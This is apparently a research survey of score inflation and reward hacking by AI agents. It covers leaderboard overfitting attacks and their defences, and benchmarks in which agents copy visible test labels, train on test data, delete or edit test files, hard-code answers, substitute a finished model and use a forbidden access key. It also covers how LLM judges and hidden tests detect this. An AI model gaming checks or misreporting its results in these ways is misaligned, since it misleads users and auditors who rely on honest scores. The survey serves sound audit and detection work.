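Consider a yes-or-no task with 5,000 hidden labels that somebody set by flipping coins, so that no model can truly exceed an accuracy of 0.50. The agent submits random guesses and receives a score for each submission. Guesses that score above 0.50 match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and guesses below 0.50 match them slightly less often. The agent reverses the answers in the latter and takes a majority vote over everything. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, describes an attack of this kind on leaderboards. After $k$ scores on $n$ labels, the combined guess has an accuracy on the reference set of roughly

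$$\Phi\!\left(0.80\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table compares this with simply keeping the best single guess:

| Scores returned | Best single guess | All guesses combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.518 | 0.545 |
| 500 | 0.521 | 0.600 |
| 5,000 | 0.526 | 0.788 |

All of these submissions would score about 0.50 on new data. Selecting the best submission alone inflates the score only a little here because the set is large, but using every score to build the next submission inflates it a lot.

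Honest searches usually overfit to an evaluation set more slowly than dishonest ones, because their candidates are real attempts at the task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored candidates on the same hidden set for up to 72 hours and saw no decline in test results. In the more intensive searches of Lyu and colleagues, however, hidden scores fell while visible scores held steady or rose. The number of scores returned from a set is therefore only a rough guide to how much a search has overfit to it.

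Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a submitter can learn from each score. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and updates the best announced score only when a submission beats it by more than one step. The new score is rounded to the nearest step; otherwise, the organiser repeats the old one. If the first submission scores 0.803, the organiser announces 0.80. A second submission with 0.808 also receives 0.80, while a third with 0.814 raises the announced score to 0.81. With a step of 0.05, the agent that submits coin flips would almost certainly see 0.50 every time and gain no information that it could combine.

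The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the announced record stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, even if the agent chooses each submission after seeing all the earlier announcements. The proof counts how much the agent could have learned. With a step of $\eta$, the record can change at most about $1/\eta$ times. If there are $k$ submissions, each change can come at one of $k$ points and take one of about $1/\eta$ values, so the number of possible histories is at most about

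$$\left(\frac{k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

The agent can react to each history in its own way, but this still limits how many different models it could ever submit. Standard bounds then hold for all of those models at once, with an error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\eta)}{\eta n}}.$$

A larger step reduces this error but makes the announcements coarser. The best balance comes when the step and the error are about equal, which gives a total error on the order of

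$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 5,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, this bound is about 0.15 before any constant factor. Errors in ordinary use should be much smaller, but the worst-case guarantee is far too loose for an audit with a tolerance of 0.02. The Ladder also gives no separate score to a submission that fails to beat the record, so it suits a contest, where only the best result matters, better than an audit of one particular model.

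*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a method closer to an audit. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, scores each model on both the visible set and the hidden one. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with random noise added to the comparison, the algorithm returns the visible score. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with noise added, and after doing so a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

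When the scores agree, the agent gets back a number it could have calculated itself and learns only that the hidden score is close to it, which reveals very little about the hidden set. The noise limits what the other answers reveal. This technique comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without exposing any one person's data. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value, even when each question depends on earlier answers. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget when the budget is large.

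These protections reduce precision because the noise adds error to the hidden scores that the algorithm returns, and the threshold hides small gaps. The hidden set must also grow with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many examples.

In an audit, the threshold serves as the tolerance. An agent uses almost none of the budget if its visible scores are accurate, but uses it up if they are inflated. This works well only if score gaps that arise without cheating are small. In the OWE-Bench task on faults in machine bearings, the hidden machines differ from the provided ones by design and the average gap was 67 points, so almost every honest submission would use part of the budget.

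## Experiments that measure inflation with hidden test sets

Honest agents also report scores that are too high, so the gap between reported and hidden-set scores can't by itself show how much inflation comes from cheating. Two experiments from 2026 therefore give agents a known way to inflate their scores and keep a hidden test set on which it doesn't work. AgentPressureBench, published in April, puts the labels of the visible set in the workspace and has a simulated user keep asking for a higher score. BaitBench, published in August, plants shortcuts in the data.

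### Perfect scores on 200 visible examples

Chen and colleagues first ran a small test in which the agent had to build a model that predicts a person's income bracket from census records. They split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 200 for a labelled visible set and 200 for a hidden set. In each round, the agent wrote a script, the experimenters ran it, and the simulated user reported the accuracy on the visible set and asked for a higher score. The user's stated target was 95%. A run ended after ten rounds, or earlier if the visible accuracy reached 100%.

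GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed five runs. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the visible set, while accuracy on the hidden set averaged about 81%. The gap of 0.19 is almost seven times the standard error of an accuracy of 0.81 on 200 examples (0.028), so chance can't explain it. GPT-5.4 usually started using the visible labels in the first or second round (1.4 on average), while Claude Opus 4.6 often made several ordinary attempts before it did so (3.6 on average).

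One of GPT-5.4's scripts shows why the hidden accuracy didn't collapse. The script first trains a reasonable combination of decision-tree models. If the file it has to make predictions for contains a label column, the script outputs that column as its predictions, and otherwise it uses the trained model. The gap of 19 points therefore reflects the errors of an ordinary model, and the same trick would have produced a smaller gap with a better model.

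This also explains why two agents in the main study that copied the visible labels had such different hidden scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 on a task about writing out Russian text in full because it kept a working lookup table for other data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.00 on a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents because it had no other method. The size of a gap is therefore a poor measure of how serious the cheating was.

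In the small test, a script that prints the answer column doesn't do what the user asked. The user asked for a trained classifier, and the script can't predict income for people whose income is unknown. An agent could claim that it followed the request, because the prompt said that the visible file contained labels and didn't forbid using them.

### The main study

AgentPressureBench has 34 tasks based on Kaggle datasets, of which 10 use tables, 12 use text and 12 use images. Each workspace holds a weak but working program, the training data and the labelled visible set. In each of up to 30 rounds, the agent edits the program and requests a score, and the user reports the score and asks for a better one. The default user is impatient, and after a round without progress demands "a materially better score" and ends the message with three exclamation marks.

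Thirteen agents each attempted all 34 tasks three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. GPT-5 mini reviewed every round and flagged some for GPT-5.4 to examine. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if GPT-5.4 found at least one round in which the agent used the visible labels as a shortcut. By this measure, 403 runs (30%) were exploitative. Exploitation occurred on every task, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never exploited the labels.

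The paper's conclusion gives a total of 462, but 403 fits the other results better. The rates for the GPT and Claude agents work out to 388 exploitative runs. A total of 403 therefore leaves 15 for the Llama and DeepSeek agents, which Chen and colleagues describe as rarely exploiting.

The count depends on an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which decided whether each run broke the rules. Four people checked a sample of 214 rounds, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 197. It missed 15 exploitative rounds and wrongly flagged two, so the true count is probably somewhat higher. GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents under test, and the sample doesn't show whether it judged its own runs more leniently.

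### Copying labels and training on them

The agents copied labels into the predictions in 52.6% of the exploitative rounds and added the labelled visible examples to the training data in 47.0%. They tuned settings on the visible labels in about a tenth of the rounds, and some rounds combined several methods. Tuning is a borderline case because the judge's instructions in the small test explicitly allowed it.

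GPT agents exploited the labels in 61.0% of runs and Claude agents in 27.3%. GPT agents copied the labels in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds, whereas Claude agents trained on them in 70.8% of theirs. Copying usually produces a perfect score, which ends the run. Training on the labels raises the score less, so the agent continues. Exploitative Claude runs therefore averaged 4.9 exploitative rounds, compared with 1.8 for GPT. Copying and training were nearly equally common when counted by rounds, but that count gives extra weight to Claude's longer runs. Copying was probably much more common than training when counted by runs.

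Claude agents also had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. One reason may be that the visible examples are real data, so training on them can slightly improve a model's performance on new examples even though it makes the visible score meaningless.

In an extreme example from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents improved a model that predicts flight delays. They had data from 2005 for training and a labelled file from 2006 for evaluation, and the hidden test set contained a million other flights from 2006. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent's final program broke the rules by training on the evaluation file or by computing features from the batch of flights it was scoring. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest hidden scores. The runs that trained on the evaluation file had a hidden AUC between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run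 that followed the rules had 0.770.

The hidden scores were accurate because no agent had seen the hidden flights. The rule-breaking models were better because they had learned from data for the right year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had to trace the evaluation labels through every submitted program to find the violations.

### Do stronger agents exploit more?

Chen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between an agent's capability and its rate of exploitation. They measure capability by the agent's average rank on the hidden sets, where 1 is the best. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

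The correlation of 0.77 is for the first five rounds, which Chen and colleagues chose because the correlation was highest there. After all 30 rounds it was 0.72. With only 13 agents, an approximate 95% interval around 0.77 runs from 0.3 to 0.94. The agents come from just four families. If the average ranks for GPT (0.62) and Claude (0.58) are right, the Llama and DeepSeek agents together must average about 0.28. Much of the correlation may reflect the difference between these four weaker agents, which rarely exploited the labels, and the other nine.

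Within the GPT family, the relationship after 30 rounds is roughly reversed. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of runs and had an average hidden rank of 0.58. The published averages imply that GPT-5.2 exploited them in only about 15% of runs and had an average hidden rank of about 0.72. GPT-5.2 may not be the better engineer, because an agent that copies the labels ends its run early and loses the chance to improve its model. Hidden rank is supposed to measure capability and predict exploitation, but it is therefore partly a result of exploitation.

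Results from programming benchmarks are also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding agents, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less often than its less capable ones. A developer's training choices may affect cheating as much as capability does.

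### How the user's tone changes the result

To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues used four agents that exploited the labels readily and three tasks, one for each kind of data. Each agent attempted each task once at each of four levels of pressure, which gives 12 runs per level:

| User's tone | Exploited by round 5 | Mean first exploitative round | Hidden performance (rank from 0 to 1) |
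|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Impatient (default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

The difference in results between a friendly and an impatient user is probably real. If tone had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 9 would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence for the apparent improvement with an abusive user is much weaker, since a split of 9 and 5 would occur by chance about one time in five.

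The impatient user got worse models. This may be partly because copying the labels ends a run, so agents that copied them early had less time for honest work. Even the friendly user asked for another improvement after every round, so the experiment has no condition without pressure.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts that look more like ordinary modelling than copying an answer column, which leaves obvious evidence in an agent's code. It uses three kinds of artificial dataset, each with 50 numerical features per example, in sizes of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The agent gets 80% of the examples for training and the other 20% as a visible test set with labels. A separate hidden test set lacks the shortcut. The agent may edit only its solution file and may use the test labels only through a fixed scoring program.

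The entity-overlap task resembles the hospital example, in which several images come from each patient. Every example belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and has the target

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\beta$ is a fixed list of weights that a model can learn, $b_e$ is an offset that is shared by all examples of entity $e$ and unrelated to the features, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. About 40% of the variance in $y$ comes from the features, 40% from the offset and 20% from the noise.

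An honest model that learns $\beta$ perfectly still misses the offset and the noise. If the targets have a standard deviation of 1, its root mean squared error (RMSE) is $\sqrt{0.4+0.2}\approx 0.77$ on either set. But each entity in the visible set also has four examples in the training data. A model can average those four targets, which include the offset, and bring its visible RMSE down to about

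$$\sqrt{0.2 + 0.2/4} = 0.5.$$

The hidden set contains only new entities, so the lookup has nothing to average. A model that relies entirely on the lookup and predicts the overall mean for unknown entities has an RMSE of 1 on the hidden set.

In the near-duplicate task, the examples have no identifiers. Prasad and colleagues generate a feature vector $u$ and a target

$$y = \beta'^\top u + \zeta,$$

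where the offset $\zeta$ is random with a standard deviation of 0.8. They then make five copies with tiny changes to the features and exactly the same target, and put four in the training data and one in the visible set. A model that finds the nearest training example and copies its target makes almost no error on the visible set. The hidden examples have no copies, so no model can expect an RMSE below 0.8 on them. A successful copier therefore has an expected gap of at least 0.8, while an honest model that has learned $\beta'$ has no expected gap.

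In the no-signal task, the features are random numbers and each label is a separate coin flip, so no model's expected accuracy on new examples is above 50%. The right response is to report that there is nothing to learn. A visible score above 50% can come only from luck or from fitting the visible labels, so the advantage does not carry over to the hidden set, whose labels are new coin flips.

### How often the agents took the bait

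Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, half with a standard prompt and half with an added rule about valid methods. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, checked each final submission for reward hacking and flagged it in 57.1% of their decisions.

The rate was 82.5% on the entity-overlap task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the no-signal task. It also fell as the dataset grew, from 70.7% at 100 examples to 52.7% at 10,000 and 47.9% at 100,000, although the entity-overlap task didn't follow this pattern. Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents can fit the honest signal more easily when they have more data.

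The size of the smallest datasets suggests another explanation. With 100 examples, the near-duplicate task has only 20 distinct feature vectors, each with 50 features, so a plain linear regression has enough weights to match all 20 targets almost exactly, including their offsets. It would score nearly perfectly on the visible set and badly on the hidden set, even if the agent had never noticed the duplicates.

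The selection effect that inflates honest scores can also produce a large gap in the small version of the no-signal task. That version has 100 examples, 20 of them visible, and the best of 100 independent sets of random guesses gets about 77% of the visible examples right on average. With 20,000 visible examples, the best would get only about 51%.

These cases could count as reward hacking because the judges' instructions covered both deliberate exploits and "ordinary optimization" that produced a solution with the expected gap. The 57.1% is therefore the share of submissions that relied on a shortcut, whether or not the agent knew it.

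Another language model read what the agents wrote about the 681 runs that both judges labelled as hacks. In 59%, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In another 33%, it mentioned only general concerns, such as overfitting. Prasad and colleagues count both groups when they report that most agents showed awareness in the large majority of their hacks, but a general remark about overfitting is weak evidence that an agent knew it was exploiting a flaw.

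The agents also ranked differently on BaitBench than on AgentPressureBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate on BaitBench, at 76.1%, and GPT-5.4 had 50.0%. On AgentPressureBench, Chen and colleagues found rates of 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.1% for GPT-5.4. A single figure for a model's tendency to cheat would therefore not describe both results.

### Why the gaps do not confirm the labels

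The runs that the judges labelled as hacks had much larger gaps than the others:

| Task type | Label | Median gap | Share that did worse on the hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | Hack | 0.250 | 96.3% |
| Classification (accuracy) | Not a hack | 0.005 | 69.4% |
| Regression (RMSE) | Hack | 1.005 | 100.0% |
| Regression (RMSE) | Not a hack | 0.012 | 72.4% |

This table gives only limited support for the labels, because the judges saw both scores before deciding and were told to label a submission as a hack if it showed the gap that the shortcut was designed to cause. A judge that ignored the code and labelled every large gap as a hack would have produced a similar table. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison a check of coherence.

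The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from a different developer gave a similar overall rate, but this agreement doesn't solve the problem because all three used the same kind of evidence. People also labelled 31 runs, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear labels. Most of the 31 runs were chosen because they were difficult, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on typical runs.

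An independent test would show the judges the code but not the hidden scores, and then compare the gaps. Chen and colleagues did this in their small test, where the judge was given only the agent's script. Such a judge would be more likely to miss a subtle shortcut, but its labels could then be checked against the gap.

The gaps are still good evidence that the scores were inflated, because of how Prasad and colleagues generated the data. Only the labeling of inflated scores as reward hacking depends on the judges.

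### When telling an agent not to cheat works

Both studies tested whether instructions reduce cheating, and their results differ greatly. Chen and colleagues used the same 12 combinations of agent and task as in their pressure experiment. With the default prompt, the agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs. With a milder instruction to treat the visible labels as part of a held-out test set "rather than training or tuning data", they still did so in 9 runs. With an explicit ban that began "Do not use public evaluation labels for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction", they did so in only one run (8.3%).

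The mild wording failed partly because it left a loophole. On the Japanese documents task, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the instruction and decided not to train on the labels, but copied them into its predictions. Under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started to propose the same shortcut on the Russian text task, noticed the rule and returned to ordinary methods. It scored 0.97 on both sets.

Prasad and colleagues added a broader rule. It told agents not to count an improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or another shortcut specific to the benchmark, and to report the problem instead. The overall rate fell by only 6.2 points:

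| Agent | Standard prompt | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The small sample in Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain the contrast. The true rate could be as low as 74% where 12 of 12 runs were exploitative and as high as 38% where 1 of 12 was, but the drop would still be more than 35 points. The choice of agents explains some of the contrast. The three models that both experiments tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved by an average of 13 points under the validity rule, twice the overall figure.

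The experiments also started from different prompts. Prasad and colleagues' standard prompt already banned the use of test labels, so their experiment measures what a second, broader rule adds to an explicit ban. An informal trial by the same team suggests that such a ban matters. The team removed four rules, including the one against training on test data, from the prompt of PostTrainBench, in which agents train language models. The agents then cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules, though the runs differed in length and in the model being trained.

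The most important difference is probably how easily an agent can tell that it is breaking the rule. Reading an answer column is a single, recognisable act, whereas averaging the targets of a group is a standard technique that works well when the same groups will appear again. The sample log in the standard BaitBench prompt includes "try target mean by group" as an experiment that an agent might run and discard. To obey the validity rule, an agent has to work out that this technique won't carry over to the data that matter, and then give up a better score.

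The studies also measured cheating differently. Chen and colleagues counted a forbidden act, which an agent can avoid. Prasad and colleagues' judges also counted an outcome, so an agent that tried to obey could still fail if it chose a method with a flaw it hadn't noticed.

However, some agents recognised the flaw and submitted the solution anyway. Among runs that were hacks under both prompts, the validity rule raised the share in which the agent called its method invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%. Agents also broke the standard prompt's explicit ban. On the no-signal task, they often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, which the judges counted as a hack only if the final submission depended on it. An explicit ban is therefore less reliable than the 8.3% figure suggests.

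Asking agents to reflect more didn't reduce hacking. In a further test, agents had to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure and give a reason. Of the runs in which agents logged any experiments, 56.3% were hacks, compared with 55.6% of matching runs without the extra step.

Other experiments also found that the effect depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems by telling it to stop and report any faulty tests. On repairs to large software projects, stricter wording reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end these repair tasks by asking for human help worked better, reducing its rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance.

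In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), explicit bans reduced cheating at puzzle games for all five models, though by less than the experimenters expected. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a short instruction not to cheat reduced the rate for most models, but six of eight still cheated sometimes. A clear ban takes almost no effort to add, so users should include one, but auditors still need to check the score.

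### How far these rates apply to ordinary work

Both benchmarks put an opportunity to cheat in every task, so they measure how often agents cheat when a shortcut is available. How often agents cheat in practice also depends on how many real projects contain such a shortcut, which neither study measured. AgentPressureBench adds a user who looks only at the score and is never satisfied. BaitBench has no such user, but it uses artificial data and prompts agents to keep looking for improvements until somebody stops them.

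Rates are much lower in some other settings. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left a labelled evaluation file in the workspace, but they explained what each file was for and applied no pressure. About 3% of runs broke the data rules. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues gave five agents an open-ended task of training a small language model and saw no cheating, even after telling agents that the results were needed for a funding demonstration. They ran few trials, and they suspect that agents didn't cheat because the task gave them plenty of legitimate changes to try.

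Both benchmarks also tested models that developers have since replaced. Cole and colleagues found a 1.3% rate of attempted cheating in newer models, but this doesn't show that newer models are more honest, because the tasks were different and the models couldn't access the hidden answers. Finding out would require running the newer models on AgentPressureBench and BaitBench with the original prompts.

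## Finding the cause of a gap or of a suspiciously good score

AgentPressureBench and BaitBench planted the shortcuts they looked for, but in ordinary work an auditor starts with the scores and has to find the cause. Editing the scorer, training on the test labels and honest work that fails on some hidden cases can all produce the same gap between the reported and reference scores. A small gap doesn't show that a run was honest, because anything that raises both scores together leaves no gap.

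Sometimes the only warning is a score that looks too good. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, rose 20% over one weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, so the engineers suspected an exploit, and they soon found one. Comparing scores across benchmarks takes little effort, but it can only raise suspicion, since a model trained mainly on one kind of task may really improve on that task alone.

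To find the cause, the auditor needs other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files | The agent altered the scorer or the tests | Whether the change affected the score |
| Access records | A program opened a protected file | Whether the submitted model depends on that file |
| Trajectory | What the agent tried, and sometimes why | Reasons and knowledge that the agent didn't write down |
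| Overlap between training and test data | The model could have learned test items | How much they raised the score |
| Verdict of an LLM judge | The run resembles a description of cheating | Whether the judge is right |

### Three checks on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025, revised May 2026) compares hidden tests, file checks and LLM judges on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and a workspace containing the problem, an unfinished solution, a file of test cases with their answers, and the script that runs the tests. The researchers had removed 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

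Afterwards, they ran each solution on the hidden cases and checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the testing files. LLM judges read the problem and the final program, but not the test cases. A person then reviewed the submissions that any of these checks flagged.

In nine of the problems, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the instructions. The table covers the other 145 problems and adds up the results of three agents, with the published percentages converted to counts:

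| Reviewers' label | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleted the test files | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a heuristic is a program that gives correct answers for many inputs without solving the problem. For example, it might compute the answer for small inputs and print 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually correct. Gabor and colleagues consider heuristics undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 30 of the 31 heuristics and hard-coded test answers three times. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote one heuristic and hard-coded answers once. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, edited the test script once and deleted test files five times.

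Nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, which is the pattern an auditor would expect from cheating. Four of the nine were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each of them failed only one hidden test. On the nine faulty problems, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts, and five of those attempts showed the same pattern. Over all 154 problems, reward hacking caused seven of the 14 gaps. There were 14 hacks in total, and the seven that produced no gap either passed every test or failed even the visible tests.

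Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The two sets of cases came from a random split of one collection, which contained too few inputs that would make a heuristic fail.

The file check also needs interpretation. Gemini deleted test files only after its solutions had passed, apparently to tidy up. It also removed the time limit from the test script, but its solution was correct under the original script too. Gabor and colleagues still count this edit as reward hacking. The edit is evidence about the agent's conduct, but it doesn't explain the score.

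The judges detected hacks better than the hidden tests did. On 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 raised three false alarms and missed two of the 12 hacks (the published categories add up to 11). Both misses involved a problem with a wrong test case, which GPT-5 could not have noticed without seeing the tests. In two of the false alarms, the program had calculated the right answer and then adjusted its decimal places to match the expected output.

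These miss rates are minimums. The human reviewers examined only 27 submissions closely and spot-checked others, so a hack that every automatic check missed would probably be counted as honest. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues found judges did substantially worse on repairs to large software projects.

### How often a flag is right

Even a judge with low error rates can be wrong about many of the runs it flags. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 runs, of which 50 have inflated scores, and it flags 90% of the inflated runs and 5% of the rest. It then flags 45 inflated runs and about 48 honest ones, so only about half of the flagged runs have inflated scores.

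If $r$ is the share of inflated runs, $s$ the share of those that the audit catches and $f$ the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged run is inflated is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $r$. The table keeps the same audit and changes only the number of inflated runs. The figures of 13 and 300 correspond to the 1.3% of trials with cheating attempts in OWE-Bench and the 30% rate of exploitation in AgentPressureBench:

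| Inflated runs per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 49 | 19% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

Figures from METR, which *EvilGenie* cites, suggest that this problem is real. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. The judge in that study missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would flag about 15 of the 18 hacks and about 35 honest runs, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

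The audit is much more reliable about the runs it doesn't flag. In the example with 50 inflated runs, only five of the roughly 907 unflagged runs are inflated. A cheap judge can therefore be used to select which runs a person should read. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes such a process for a benchmark of command-line tasks. An AI agent will review every passing trial in a submission, and the submitters can challenge its claims. The organisers also plan to publish the judge so that submitters can check their work in advance, although this would let a dishonest submitter revise a run until the judge no longer flags it.

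A second check on the flagged runs helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. With the same error rates, it would again flag about 40 of the 45 inflated runs and only two or three of the 48 honest ones, so about 94% of the remaining flags would be correct. If both checks misread the same line of code, the second adds nothing. Two judges given the same evidence, as in BaitBench, therefore help less than one judge combined with a different kind of test, such as rerunning the program without the suspicious part.

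### When training on the test raises the official score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much can depend on a judge when the reference set is public. Each agent receives a base language model, which can continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to train the model for one benchmark. The study uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calls to software functions, creative writing and health advice.

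The agent can use the internet, choose its own training data and run the scoring script while it works. At the end, the organisers score the submitted model on the same public benchmark. An agent that trains on the test questions raises both the score it measures and the official one, so there is little or no gap between them.

Rank and colleagues forbid agents to train on the test questions or answers, which they call contamination. They also require agents to submit the supplied base model after training it themselves, rather than substitute another model. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and gives separate verdicts on contamination and model substitution. A flagged run receives the base model's score. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, the base models average 1.5%, while models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 average 75.9%, so a false alarm can erase nearly the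 whole score.

In an expanded round of testing, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. It also had the highest overall score of any agent, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions.

Opus 4.6's flags were concentrated on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that accounted for eight of them. Opus 4.6 attempted it three times with each of four base models. None of its flags involved the base model SmolLM3, so the judge must have flagged eight of the nine attempts with the other three. The 14% average is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would find on a particular task.

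Kimi K2.5 broke the contamination rule on four benchmarks, GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest overall score (21.6%), so the evidence for the link comes mostly from Opus 4.6. The organisers found one case of model substitution. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B and admitted this in a comment in its script.

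The agents' code and comments often showed what had happened. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA, repeated them ten times and wrote that it did this to overfit. Opus 4.6 labelled one training example as an exact BFCL sample. In another run, it copied problems from HumanEval and added a suffix to the function names, but left the logic and tests unchanged.

In other cases it is less clear whether the agent cheated or made a mistake, but the official score is equally unreliable either way. Opus 4.6 studied which BFCL questions its model got wrong and then wrote training examples to address those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although the judge's instructions allow agents to view the questions. In another run, Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, perhaps without knowing it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max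 trained on BFCL's evaluation data with three of the four base models, but the website that hosts the data labels them "train".

GPT-5.1 Codex Max also trained the base model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own instruction-following version. This run presumably passed the judge, because a flagged run would have received the base score. The result may be sound, since a small model can improve a lot by specialising in one task. But the same agent often trained on BFCL's test data, and Rank and colleagues don't report how often their judge makes mistakes.

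The judge's instructions can also conflict. They list unclear overlap as disallowed, but require the judge to clear a run if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. And the judge considers only contamination and model substitution. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro changed its model's configuration so that the scoring script would format the questions differently, and mentioned this in its final message. In another, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used an access key meant only for scoring to generate training data, more than four hours after noting that this was forbidden. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was by then no longer in the text the model could see. Unlike a score, the trajectory shows both the violation and a possible reason for it.

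### Looking for test items in the training data

An auditor can also search the training data for test questions. Exact matching finds verbatim copies, but it misses paraphrases and other derived versions. For example, in one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to keep HumanEval out of its training data by searching for more than 70 of the benchmark's function names. That filter would miss copies with changed names, such as those Opus 4.6 made.

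*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open language models, describes a broader search. A program shortlists pairs of training samples and benchmark questions. An LLM judge then decides whether the sample copies or paraphrases the question, gives away its answer or method, or only resembles it in style. The developers checked 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These were only around 0.09% of their post-training data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total.

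The share of matching questions limits how much memorised answers can raise a score. Suppose a model would get 80% of a benchmark right without any leak, and it has memorised the answers to 6% of the questions. If those questions are of average difficulty, the expected increase is

$$0.06 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.012.$$

The leaked questions could have raised the score by at most 0.06, even if the model would otherwise have failed all of them. This amount of overlap can't explain a gap of 0.20, but overlap concentrated in one benchmark might.

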